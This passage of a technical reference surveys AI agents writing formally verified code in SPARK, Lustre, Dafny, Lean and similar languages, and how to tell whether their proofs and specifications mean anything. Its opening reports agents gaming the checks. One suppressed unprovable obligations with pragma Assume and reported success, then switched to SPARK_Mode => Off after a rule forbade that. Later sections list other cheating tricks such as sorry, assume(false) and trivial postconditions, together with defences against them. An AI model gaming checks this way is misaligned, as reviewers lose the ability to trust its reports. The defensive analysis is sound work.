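In Philipp's project, the agent couldn't prove some obligations in its first version of the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM, so it suppressed them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and a rule was added to the agent's instruction file against using the pragma to cover for weak code or contracts. The agent stopped doing that, but it began marking code as `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places, which had much the same effect.

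In the drone service, such a pass could have hidden a real fault. If Aiello had accepted the justifications the agent filled the code with, nobody would have had a reason to investigate the faulty camera footprint.

Models do the same in other languages. Bursuc and colleagues built a filter to catch cheating in their Dafny, Verus and Lean tests, based partly on tricks they had seen models use. It looks for commands that switch off the proof, such as `assume(false)` in Verus and `sorry` in Lean. They also guarded against models replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`, which any code satisfies. They read five randomly chosen passes for each language and task source, and found no cheating the filter had missed.

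Nobody has published how often agents do this in SPARK. The agent in the later memcp project used neither assumptions nor justifications, but it also had less trouble with its proofs and so less reason to use them. In both bad cases, the agent used these features after failing to prove something, so the risk is probably greatest in code that is wrong or hard to prove.

### Proofs of nothing

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds only because the specification says nothing or its assumptions can never hold. The simplest case in SPARK is an empty postcondition:

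```ada
procedure Sort (A : in out Vector)
  with Post => True;
```

A body that leaves the array untouched meets this contract. Leaving out the postcondition altogether has the same effect.

A precondition that no caller can meet is harder to spot in a long contract:

```ada
procedure Stop (Speed : in out Natural)
  with Pre => Speed > 200 and Speed < 100, Post => Speed = 0;
```

If the precondition of `Stop` contradicts itself, GNATprove can prove the postcondition even if the body does nothing, because anything follows from a contradiction. The mistake normally shows up when GNATprove analyses a call to `Stop` and can't prove the precondition there. But if the only caller is written in C or excluded from proof, GNATprove never checks the precondition.

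In a Lustre contract, the same mistake looks like this:

```lustre
assume speed > 200;
assume speed < 100;
```

No run satisfies both assumptions, so Kind 2 can prove any guarantee. It would detect the mistake if another node called this one, but it does not detect it in the top node of a program.

The equations can also contain a contradiction. In Kind 2's dialect, `any { x : int | x < 0 and x > 0 }` stands for an arbitrary integer that meets the condition, but no integer does. Kind 2's manual shows that when a node contains this expression, the tool will prove that the node's output is both positive and negative.

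Other assumptions are possible to meet but rule out nearly everything of interest. The same manual describes a stopwatch with two buttons, one to start or stop it and one to reset it. The contract should assume that nobody presses both at once:

```lustre
assume not (reset and toggle);
```

If the author writes `or` instead of `and`, the contract assumes that nobody ever presses either button. Kind 2 can still prove the guarantees, but only for a stopwatch that stays at zero forever.

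### Testing the defences

The most direct defence is to list everything that GNATprove accepted without proof and have a person review it. In its guide for teams, AdaCore asks them to review every justification and every `pragma Assume`. GNATprove's `--assumptions` switch adds a list of the called subprograms that it didn't fully verify. The list leaves out unverified callers, so it wouldn't show that a C program calls `Stop`.

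A script can reject some constructs. The SPARK track of the vericoding benchmark rejects any answer that contains `pragma Assume` or `SPARK_Mode => Off`, according to *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*. That would stop the one-line trick in `Midpoint`, but a complete list needs more entries. GNATprove counts justified checks separately from unproved ones, so a rule that only requires zero unproved checks would accept the drone agent's justifications. The list should also include `Skip_Proof`, `Skip_Flow_And_Proof`, and ghost subprograms without bodies. Some other annotations add assumptions that GNATprove doesn't verify.

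The track also fails any run in which GNATprove generated no checks. Its author once accepted such a run by mistake. A run can lack checks by accident. *Proving and writing SPARK proofs*, the guide to adacovex, a small tool that runs GNATprove, points out that marking a package's declarations as SPARK doesn't make GNATprove analyse the package's body. The body needs its own mark. If GNATprove never analyses the body, there are no unproved checks for it, so the result looks clean.

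This rule catches a program that escaped analysis completely, but it misses one in which an agent excluded nine subprograms out of ten, because some checks remain. A large drop in the number of checks since the last run would be a better warning. Whoever runs GNATprove also has to read its output, because the exit code doesn't show whether it proved everything. AdaCore's *gnatprove*, an instruction file for agents, warns about this and requires each run to record its exact command line, so a reviewer can see how the agent ran the tool.

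Another defence, which the SPARK track uses, is to submit deliberately wrong code and check that it fails. An empty body would expose the problem with both `Sort` and `Stop`, because GNATprove would accept it. A body that returns the lower position would do the same for the weak `Midpoint` contract from the start of this reference. Such a test is only as good as the wrong bodies somebody thinks of. It checks the contract and the test set-up, so it can't detect an assumption that an agent later adds to its own code.

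Locking the specification stops a model from weakening it. Bursuc and colleagues gave each model a file with gaps, took back only the text for the gaps, and inserted it into the original file. They worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, turning the specification in between into a comment that the checker ignores, but no model did. This trick wouldn't work in Ada, where every comment ends at the end of its line. Ada also usually keeps a package's public declarations and contracts in a separate file from the bodies, so a project can reject any change to that file. But locking a file also preserves any mistakes in the contract, so if an agent wrote the contract, a person has to approve it before the file is locked.

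Tools can find many contradictions themselves. With `--proof-warnings=on`, GNATprove looks for preconditions and assumptions that are always false, and for code that can never run. This could catch `Stop`, but the option is off by default because each extra check takes about a second. For Lustre, Kind 2 similarly checks whether any environment could satisfy a component's assumptions. The two lines about `speed` would fail this check. Kind 2 can also detect the impossible `any` expression.

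Kind 2 also checks that the program can reach each mode in its contract. This would catch the mistaken assumption in the stopwatch contract, which has separate modes for resetting, running and stopped, because under that assumption the program can never reach the first two. The check would not catch the mistake if the author had written the contract without modes. Users can also switch the check off with `--check_reach false`, so the agent should not choose the command line for the final run.

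None of these checks detects an assumption that is too narrow but not contradictory. If the precondition of `Stop` were `Speed = 1`, a caller could meet it, so GNATprove would have no contradiction to report, and a body that subtracts 1 from the speed would pass.

### Why some code has to stay outside

A benchmark can simply ban all of these features because its tasks only calculate results from their inputs. But a program that communicates over a network eventually has to call code that GNATprove can't analyse, so Philipp rejected a blanket ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` and relied on the instruction file and human review.

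NVIDIA is stricter and lets programmers exclude a body only if it needs an Ada feature that SPARK forbids. They must explain why in a comment and switch Ada's run-time checks back on for that body. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* also requires another engineer to review the excluded code. For some other constructs, such as floating-point arithmetic, NVIDIA uses an automatic rule checker, and an engineer must review every exception.

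A project with coding agents could combine the two approaches. Philipp's excluded code is already in its own packages, so a script could allow `SPARK_Mode => Off` in those files and reject it everywhere else. An agent could then exclude hard-to-prove code only by moving it into one of a few files that people read closely.

Testing gives some evidence about code that has to stay outside the proof, because a test with contract checks switched on can expose a false contract. In memcp, a C function closes the database, and its SPARK contract requires the program's reference to the database to be empty afterwards. GNATprove can't prove this, so Aiello read the C code and ran the tests with these checks on. AdaCore reports that the program would stop if the contract were violated. A `pragma Assume` can also be checked at run time, but the false assumption in `Midpoint` would fail only in a test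 with positions beyond the billionth.

### Exits with names

SPARK makes this kind of cheating fairly easy to find. To make GNATprove accept something unproved, an agent has to use one of a few documented constructs, and a text search can find nearly all of them. Projects can make the search more reliable by declaring the whole program to be SPARK in a configuration file. AdaCore's *Identifying SPARK Code* recommends this when most of the program is in SPARK. GNATprove then skips only the code that someone has explicitly excluded. The search has to include the configuration files, because an agent could also change the setting there.

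Lustre has even fewer ways to get a pass without correct code. In Kind 2 the main ones are `assert`, the assumptions of the top node, and imported nodes, which have a contract but no equations. An agent that couldn't make a node meet its contract could declare the node imported, and Kind 2 would accept the contract without proof, but anyone could find this by searching the code for `imported`.

A search can't detect a missing postcondition. *A benchmark for SPARK proof work* proposes that an empty postcondition should disqualify a pass just as `pragma Assume` does, and a script could enforce that. But an agent could satisfy the script with `Post => A'Length = A'Length`, which is always true. Bursuc and colleagues judged that roughly 9% of the specifications for the passing solutions they read were too weak, although the models had not tampered with them.

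## Who checks that the specification is right?

The contract for `Midpoint` requires only that the result lie between `Lo` and `Hi`, so a body that always returns `Lo` satisfies it. This contract is incomplete. Everything it states is true of a correct midpoint function, but it leaves out most of what users need. A contract can also be false, like this one:

```ada
Post => Midpoint'Result = (Hi - Lo) / 2
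```

Its author forgot to add `Lo`. For positions 10 and 20 it requires the result 5, which isn't even between them.

GNATprove accepts many wrong bodies as well as correct ones under the incomplete contract, without a warning. It can't prove a correct body against the false contract, and the failed check gives the programmer a reason to look at the contract. But if a model makes the same mistake in the contract and the code, the proof succeeds.

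*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. Tools can often determine whether a specification is strong or weak. A strong specification can still be wrong. The false contract is strong, for example, because it fixes the result for every pair of positions. A weak contract can also be good enough. The improved contract for `Midpoint` lets the distances to `Lo` and `Hi` differ by at most one, so it allows either 2 or 3 as the midpoint of 1 and 4, and a binary search works with both.

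### Three ways to divide the work

If a person writes the contract and the model writes only the code, the model's misreadings can't get into the contract, so a proof is worth more than under any other arrangement. But people write wrong contracts too. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 161 short programming problems with specifications in Lean, and reports that each specification took a person about 25 minutes to write and a colleague another 15 to review. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and Thakur, Lee and colleagues accepted every finding. Claude Opus 4.6 had written code and completed a proof for 34 of the problems with faulty specifications.

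If a model drafts the contract and a person reviews it, as in Philipp's project, the proof is worth about as much as the review. The reviewer has to know the subject. Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*, report on a 2025 research seminar where one group called it a bad idea for non-experts to use a language model to formally describe a system's surroundings, because they can't judge the output. The way a contract is written also matters. In an experiment presented at the seminar, 181 people answered questions about logical formulas, and removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. A project could therefore tell its agent to write `Lo <= Hi` instead of `not (Lo > Hi)`.

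When a model writes both the specification and the code, a proof shows only that the two agree. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows that this agreement can mean little. One model turned a clinical trial's entry rules into a formal condition, and another wrote code that had to meet it. When both started from the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt. When each read the original text separately, with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, only 54 of 91 (59%) passed.

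Maji caused some of that disagreement by telling one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer limits that the text only implied. The models were also small. Even so, the 50 early passes were no evidence that the models had understood the rules. In one later case, a weaker model passed by writing code that called the other model's condition directly.

### Is it enough to read the contracts?

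At the end of its post on the drone service, AdaCore tells readers that with SPARK "you need only review the specification" carefully, and that a cursory look at the rest should be enough. This is good advice when the contract is complete and easier to understand than the code. Notes from the University of Edinburgh give the example of a procedure for whole-number square roots. A version of it could read:

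```ada
procedure Find_Root (N : Natural; R : out Integer)
  with Post => R * R <= N and then N < (R + 1) * (R + 1);
```

For an input of 10, the result must be 3, because 9 is at most 10 and 16 is more. The body might need a loop and several invariants, but the reviewer doesn't have to read them. The contract also excludes negative results without an explicit condition. However, it has a flaw that a reviewer could easily miss. For inputs of 2,147,395,600 (46,340²) or more, the second product exceeds the largest 32-bit integer. GNATprove would report this because it also checks contracts for overflow.

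Other contracts are as long as the code. AdaCore's *Basic Examples* has a procedure with a one-line body, `X := X + 1;`, and a four-line contract. The postcondition, `X = X'Old + 1`, repeats the body. Hash functions have the same problem on a larger scale. Thakur and colleagues point out that a specification of MD5, an old hash function, has to describe the exact computation. Such a specification is still useful if it closely follows the published standard and the optimised code doesn't, but the reviewer has a lot to read. SPARK also lets programmers define a function as a single expression. GNATprove then uses that expression as the postcondition, as AdaCore explains, so a mistake in the function is also in its specification.

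Many contracts are too incomplete for AdaCore's advice to work. AdaCore's guide to contracts says a postcondition may specify behaviour "partly or completely", and code proved only free of run-time errors may have contracts that state little more than numeric ranges. The drone service was a program of this kind. Someone who read only its contracts could learn that a camera's footprint stays within certain limits, but not whether the formula for it is right. The reviewer would also have to find and check the unproved axiom about sines. What a postcondition such as `Is_Sorted (A)` guarantees depends on how `Is_Sorted` is defined, so reviewers also have to read every function that a contract uses.

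### From English to contracts

The published case closest to industrial practice is Collins Aerospace's infant-incubator study, in which a coding agent succeeded only with added rules for translating the English requirements. Those requirements filled about 37 pages of text, tables and figures in a 147-page document. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues call the rules "expert-curated" in *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*. The team extracted the rules from a requirement whose contract humans had already verified, and refined those that failed. One rule has the agent label each contract with the page its requirement came from, which makes the contracts much easier to review.

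The agent's contracts had to pass proofs against the incubator's control code, along with tests. These checks would probably have caught a contract that contradicted the code, but they could have missed one that left something out. For example, the heater's setting must not change while the temperature is in the desired range, and code that obeys this rule would also satisfy a contract that omitted it. Tahat and colleagues report no independent comparison of the finished contracts with the document.

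*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* reports such a comparison for its tool, SpecVerify, using 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin. A NASA team had already translated most of them by hand into structured English, which the team's tools converted to Lustre for Kind 2 to check. SpecVerify used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write assertions for a checker of C programs.

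The researchers judged 46 of Claude's 58 properties (79%) logically equivalent to NASA's. Some of the other 12 had no NASA version to compare with, because NASA's team had formalised only 54 of the requirements. Both routes settled 27 requirements, which is nearly as many as possible with these tools, because none of them could decide 29 of the 58. SpecVerify gave no false positives and two false negatives, while NASA's route gave two false positives and six false negatives. Other models did much worse than Claude. An OpenAI model produced usable assertions for only 35 requirements and settled 15, and the small Llama 3.1 8B failed entirely.

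Claude misunderstood two requirements, and two of its other properties lacked an assumption that NASA's team had made. One misunderstanding came from a poor document. The system compares three copies of a signal, and the document describes any difference between them as an error, but the code takes a majority vote and treats the odd one out as faulty. One missing assumption was that the aircraft weighs more than zero, which the document never states and an engineer would hardly think to write down. NASA's team had also made a mistake in one property, connecting a constant 0 where the logic needed to add 1, so the check ignored inputs above 50.

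CLEVER replaces this comparison by hand with a proof. The model reads a description in English, writes a specification, and has to prove it equivalent to a reference that it didn't see while writing. It then writes code and proves that the code meets the reference. In 2025 the best systems completed one problem of the 161, which was to add two integers. Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard* still lists one as the best score under its ten-minute limit. Sosso and colleagues used newer models, better tools and different time limits:

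| Model | Specification proved equivalent | Code proved as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46 | 35 |

Claude had an extra run on the problems it had not yet matched. Most of the remaining gap comes from the references. Claude matched 65 of the 80 sound ones. Fifteen of the faulty references joined two conditions with "and" where the author meant "if". For example, "The input is positive and the result is its square root" is false for every negative input, whatever the program does. In 13 further problems, the English had a second reasonable meaning, and Claude matched none of the references. The equivalence proof also has a loophole, because it counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can meet either of them. This happened twice.

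These problems are short exercises, and the results probably don't carry over to descriptions of whole systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested mainly open models on TLA+, a language for describing such systems, and at most 8.6% of the specifications were correct in meaning. An incomplete specification can still be useful. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

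### Restricting the English

NASA's tool for structured English is called FRET, and it tries to prevent misreadings at the start. An engineer writes each requirement as a sentence with fixed parts, such as this one for an autopilot:

> in roll_hold mode AP shall always satisfy overshoot <= 0.1

According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), every FRET sentence needs a component, the word "shall" and a response, and it may also have a scope, a condition, a probability and a timing. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, and NASA's tools can generate a Lustre contract from the translation.

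Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, describe how this worked on the Lockheed Martin systems. One requirement was that "exceeding sensor limits shall latch an autopilot pullup" when the autopilot is in control. The team couldn't tell whether the aircraft had to pull up in the same step or in the next one. In Lustre the two readings are roughly:

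```lustre
guarantee (limits and autopilot) => pullup;
guarantee true -> ((autopilot and pre autopilot and pre limits)
                   => pullup);
```

Both readings were false for Lockheed Martin's model of the system. In the counterexample to the second reading, the aircraft pulled up the first time it exceeded the limits but not the second time. After some simulation, the team found a weaker property that did hold, in which the aircraft pulls up only if it had stayed within the limits for at least three steps before exceeding them. That property describes what the system does, but it doesn't establish that an autopilot should ignore a repeated warning. An engineer who weakens a requirement until the proof succeeds may be writing a bug into the specification.

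FRET makes the writer choose one meaning, but it can't check whether the choice is right. Its translation can also contain errors. An early version of the Lustre translation left out the last permitted step in "within two steps". The team knew temporal logic well and still made this mistake, which they found by automated testing.

Language models seem to benefit from the structure too. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that translating English into FRET's language first gave more accurate results than translating it directly into temporal logic. It also cites other work in which a similar intermediate step improved correctness by 18% to 43%.

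### Testing the specification

Several checks can expose faults in a contract. The table applies them to three contracts for `Midpoint`. The third, `Midpoint'Result - Lo = Hi - Midpoint'Result`, requires an exact midpoint, which doesn't exist for positions such as 1 and 4.

| Check | Incomplete: between `Lo` and `Hi` | False: `(Hi - Lo) / 2` | Impossible: exact midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for inputs that allow no result | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
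| Run the contract on right answers | Misses it | Finds it, unless `Lo` is always 0 | Finds it, if a test has no exact midpoint |
| Run the contract on wrong answers | Finds it | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| Change the code and repeat the proof | Finds it | Misses it | No proved code to change |
| Compare the program with published answers | Finds it if the code is wrong | Finds it, unless `Lo` is always 0 | No proved program to compare |

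The first check, realizability, can expose conflicting requirements, and Kind 2 performs it for Lustre contracts. In one Lockheed Martin system, Mavridou and colleagues found several pairs of requirements that could apply at the same time although no output could satisfy both. But a contract that requires nothing is also realizable, so passing this check is weak evidence that the specification is right.

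Running correct code with its SPARK contracts enabled as run-time checks can expose a false contract but never an incomplete one. Correct code satisfies an incomplete contract on every input. To find what a contract leaves out, somebody has to test it with wrong outputs and see whether it rejects them. Both kinds of test cover only the cases somebody chose.

Changing the code is a way to automate the search for wrong answers that the specification allows. *MutDafny* (2025) makes small changes to a program and runs the prover again. If a changed program still passes, the specification may be too weak. But some changes don't affect the result, such as replacing `>` with `>=` in `Find_Max`, which gives the same maximum. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) notes that people have to sort out many such false alarms by hand, and that the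 method can still miss weaknesses.

DafnyCert, a tool by Silva and colleagues, removes most of the manual work by running both versions on generated inputs until their results differ. One example program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its contract required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, which Dafny proved met the contract, and found a ladder for which the original program returned 462. To show that a specification is strong, the tool proves that any two results the contract allows for the same input must be equal.

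Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 proved Dafny methods and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. Of the 218 labels in the collection that people had assigned by hand, 20 were wrong, and 19 of those 20 were on weak specifications labelled strong. People evidently overlook gaps in a contract more easily than they imagine them. IronFleet, a serious distributed system proved in Dafny, also had a weak specification, which didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the proof still succeeded.

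None of this would expose the false `Midpoint` contract, which allows only one result, and that result is wrong. Finding that kind of fault requires an expected answer from an independent source. Published test data exposed the faulty FrodoKEM encoder, and testing against OpenSSH exposed the swapped fields in the SSH code. But such tests cover few inputs, and most new programs have no such tests.

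A team without a standard can have two models formalise the same text separately and compare the results. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) does this across different specification languages. Disagreements can reveal a second reasonable meaning in the text, but only the requirement's author or user can confirm which meaning they intended. Agreement is limited evidence that the specification is right, since both models may misread a sentence in the same way.

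## Is a restricted language better for this than C, Rust, Dafny or Lean?

Nobody has fairly compared SPARK or Lustre with C, Rust, Dafny or Lean, and the published pass rates can't replace such a comparison. The difference between restricted and unrestricted languages is also one of degree, because nearly every language used for proof restricts something.

| Language | Main limits on the programmer | Ordinary integers | What finds the proof |
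|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | Few ways to make hidden changes | Machine | SMT solvers, with hints |
| Lustre | No unbounded loops or dynamic memory | Mathematical, by default in Kind 2 | SMT solvers, often without hints |
| C | Very few | Machine | SMT solvers, with many annotations |
| Rust | Ownership rules for memory | Machine | SMT solvers, with hints |
| Dafny | No direct control of memory | Mathematical | SMT solvers, with hints |
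| Lean | Programs are mathematical functions | Mathematical | Whoever writes the proof, with some automation |

C and Rust have no provers of their own, but Frama-C adds contracts and proof to C, and Verus does the same for Rust. Microsoft researchers designed Dafny for proof. Lean is a programming language and an interactive prover, so the same file can contain a program and the steps of its proof.

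### The case for leaving things out

Ochem, whose company sells SPARK tools, argues that "the choice of programming language matters" when AI writes the code. Ochem considers SPARK harder to write than Python, but worth it where correctness is important.

The clearest advantage is that a restricted language leaves less to prove. Take a procedure that sets one parameter to 0 and another to 1. In SPARK the contract needs only the result:

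```ada
procedure Set (A, B : out Integer)
  with Post => A = 0 and B = 1;
```

The C version, with a Frama-C contract, needs more:

```c
/*@ requires \valid(a) && \valid(b) && \separated(a, b);
    assigns *a, *b;
    ensures *a == 0 && *b == 1; */
void set(int *a, int *b);
```

The `requires` line states that both pointers point to usable memory and that the two regions don't overlap. The `assigns` line states that the function changes nothing else. Frama-C has to prove the `requires` line at every call and the `assigns` line for the function body. In SPARK, the language rules and flow analysis handle all of this before the solvers start, so a model can't omit it.

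Automatic solvers also seem to help models a lot. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* estimated what made 110 Dafny programs hard for language models to annotate. Each extra proof helper in the human solution, such as a lemma or an assertion that the solver needed, reduced the odds of success by about 44%, while each extra line of ordinary code reduced them by only 7%. A language that needs fewer helpers should therefore be easier for a model, though the study didn't compare languages.

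*AlgoVeri* tracked the errors of Gemini 3 Flash over 15 rounds of feedback and repair. In Dafny, the model corrected its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, where code must satisfy both Rust's rules and Verus's own, syntax and type errors persisted to the end. In Lean, the model kept citing lemmas that don't exist. This is evidence for simple notation and good automation rather than for restriction, since Rust restricts the use of memory more than Dafny does, and the model had more trouble with Verus.

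A more expressive language can also give a model more ways to cheat. In Lean, a model can write `sorry` in place of a proof, declare the result as an axiom, or redefine a name used in the theorem. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of `IsGreatest`, which should mean that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. If a model redefines it to mean only that the number belongs to the set, the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. Lwin's software therefore rejects new definitions that change the meaning of names in the theorem. Lean has one good defence of its own, a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, including those inherited from other files.

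### The case for expressive languages

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann makes the opposing case in *Prediction* (2025), though he doesn't discuss restricted languages directly. He expects AI to make proofs easy to produce even in systems such as Isabelle and Lean, where they used to take enormous effort. His example is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. By 2009 its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. If a model can write those 23 lines, there is less reason to choose a language for the ease of its proofs. If the model makes up an invalid proof step, the checker rejects it.

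Meyer takes a middle position. He wants models to propose both code and contracts, and a prover to check them against each other, but he would do this in general-purpose languages such as Eiffel and Dafny. He hopes models will also learn to write the loop invariants that many programmers find daunting.

Results from 2026 support Kleppmann's prediction about proofs. Lwin gave coding agents 100 Lean proof tasks from existing software projects, including compilers and circuit libraries. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 5, solved 99 at low effort and all 100 at its higher setting. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 93 at low effort for $69 in total. The benchmark's rules allow a proof to rely on unproved statements already in the project. Under a stricter rule, the agents' scores were between 82 and 89.

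The agents only had to prove given statements about given code, which is easier than writing a verified program. Lwin also reports a much larger proof, about 28,600 lines long, that every computation in a small but powerful typed language eventually stops. GPT-6 Astra wrote it with strategic guidance from a person. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, although they had the original proof to follow.

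The best example for an ordinary program comes from Lean's own website. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI translated the C compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's test suite, and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. This theorem is useful but doesn't fully specify what zlib should do. It would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both left their input unchanged, so tests are still needed to check that the output is in the right format.

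Expressive languages can also handle programs and proofs that restricted ones can't. Ordinary SPARK ownership rules out doubly linked lists, and Lustre excludes nearly everything except controllers. When GNATprove's solvers failed on two obligations in Philipp's project, the agent had to prove them in Isabelle/HOL. AlgoVeri argues that Lean's proofs are easier to trust than Dafny's. Dafny depends on a very large SMT solver, and researchers have found serious bugs in such solvers, while a small kernel checks every Lean proof. Anyone can write another kernel and recheck the same proof. SPARK depends on SMT solvers too, so its restrictions give it no advantage here.

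A shortage of training data is a further problem for small languages, as the section on Lustre described. It can affect unrestricted languages too, and AlgoVeri attributes the poor results in Verus partly to a lack of examples.

### What 82%, 44% and 27% measure

The best-known comparison is the vericoding benchmark of September 2025. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and asked nine models to write code and proofs for them. They report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The models are now old, so the figures are at best a baseline.

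A task counts as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it, so the rates also don't describe any one model. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. The rates cover only about 6,900 of the specifications, because some failed quality checks and Bursuc and colleagues reported another large Lean collection separately.

The order of the languages depends on where the tasks came from:

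| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on very large numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| Simple functions from NumPy, a numerical library | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| A larger NumPy set | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| Verina, a set of programming problems | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |

Lean did better than Verus on two of these sets. The larger NumPy set made up a quarter of the Lean tasks and used a Lean feature so new that the models had probably seen few examples of it. Without that set, Lean's overall rate would be about 33%.

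Models had also translated many of the tasks from one language to another. Roughly 15% of the solved tasks that Bursuc and colleagues read were poorly translated, so a task could have different requirements in different languages. They suspect that Lean also suffered because the models had learned it mostly from mathematics rather than programs, and because the test showed them the state of their proof only five times per task, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

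Later tests have much higher success rates, but usually on easier tasks. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (January 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 side by side on 110 Dafny programs and obtained verified annotations for 108 of them (98.2%) within eight attempts. The rate on the first attempt was about half that. The code already existed, averaged 23 lines before annotation, and came with tests that the finished contracts had to satisfy. The two failures were fast modular exponentiation, for which people had needed four lemmas, and prime factorisation, for which they had needed ten.

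Models have improved quickly at this work. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with missing hints, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7%.

Writing whole algorithms is much harder. AlgoVeri set 77 textbook problems, such as balanced trees and shortest paths, with matching contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% in Dafny, 12% in Verus and 12% in Lean. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40%, 25% and 8%. A program counted as a solution only if it passed the prover and another language model judged that it used the requested algorithm. In Lean, that model rejected half of the GPT-5.3 Codex programs that had passed the prover.

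Dafny's lead in AlgoVeri is large for all but one of the models, so it is probably real for tasks of this kind. The exception, the open model Devstral 2, did slightly better in Verus than in Dafny when it had a single try. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain, because another open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better in Lean than in Verus when it had ten tries.

Results within one language can vary just as much. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search (2026)*, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off solved 24.6% of 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, hardly better than the roughly 22% that GPT-5 solved in the original test. In Lwin's experiment, with the same language and effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 of the 100 tasks when it ran in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents. That 26-point gap is wider than the gap between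 Verus and Lean in the original benchmark.

### The same code with different integers

Dafny accepts the faulty midpoint function from the start of this reference:

```dafny
method Midpoint(lo: nat, hi: nat) returns (m: nat)
  requires lo <= hi
  ensures lo <= m <= hi
{
  m := (lo + hi) / 2;
}
```

Dafny is right to accept the formula, because the type `nat` has no largest value and the sum can't overflow. GNATprove rejects the same formula because SPARK's integers do have a largest value, and Verus would reject it for Rust's ordinary integer types for the same reason. A model that gave this same answer in all three languages would score one pass and two failures.

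Eight of nine models solved the running-product task from the vericoding benchmark in Dafny, but none solved it in Verus or Lean. *A benchmark for SPARK proof work* attributes the Verus failures to the translation to bounded integers, which creates an overflow proof obligation that never arises in Dafny.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from SPARK. In *Proving a cumulative-product loop with a bounded result type*, the programmer kept the same language, prover and algorithm but changed the result type to `Big_Integer`, SPARK's unbounded integer. The programmer reports that every overflow obligation then disappeared and that the prover proved the postcondition.

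The explanation works less well for Lean, whose usual integers are unbounded like Dafny's. In one example from Bursuc and colleagues, the same task uses the unbounded `Int` in Lean but an 8-bit type in Verus. If the running-product task followed that pattern, the models failed in Lean for some other reason, most likely because they had to write out a proof that Dafny's solver finds by itself.

AlgoVeri matched its contracts carefully but kept this difference, and it attributes Dafny's high scores partly to unbounded integers and automatic memory management. These work well for some programs, but Dafny's integers can take up more memory as they grow, which most flight controllers can't allow. A lower pass rate with machine integers may mean that the proof covers more of what can go wrong.

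### Proof for C and Java

Models have been trained on far more C than SPARK, Dafny or Lean, so C is a good test of whether a model's familiarity with a language makes up for the language's difficulty. VeCoGen (2024) had a model write C from a formal specification and an English description, then repair the program if the prover rejected it. It solved 13 of 15 programming-contest problems, according to a summary in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026). Fifteen short problems are too few to say much about C in general.

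Beg and colleagues tested annotations on a larger scale. They started with 506 C programs, discarded 151 that were empty or incomplete, and asked three models to annotate the rest in a single attempt. They then ran Frama-C on the proof obligations the annotations produced. On average it proved about 94% of them for DeepSeek-V3.2, 83% for OLMo 3.1 and 82% for GPT-5.2.

These are not pass rates for programs, because the models chose what to state. An annotation like `ensures \result == \result;` would count as a success, and Beg and colleagues did find annotations that were trivially true. The averages also cover at most 177 runs per solver and model, although there were 355 programs. Two simple rule-based tools averaged 99% and 72%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which tool produced which results. None of these results can be compared with those from a test in which someone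 else sets the contract.

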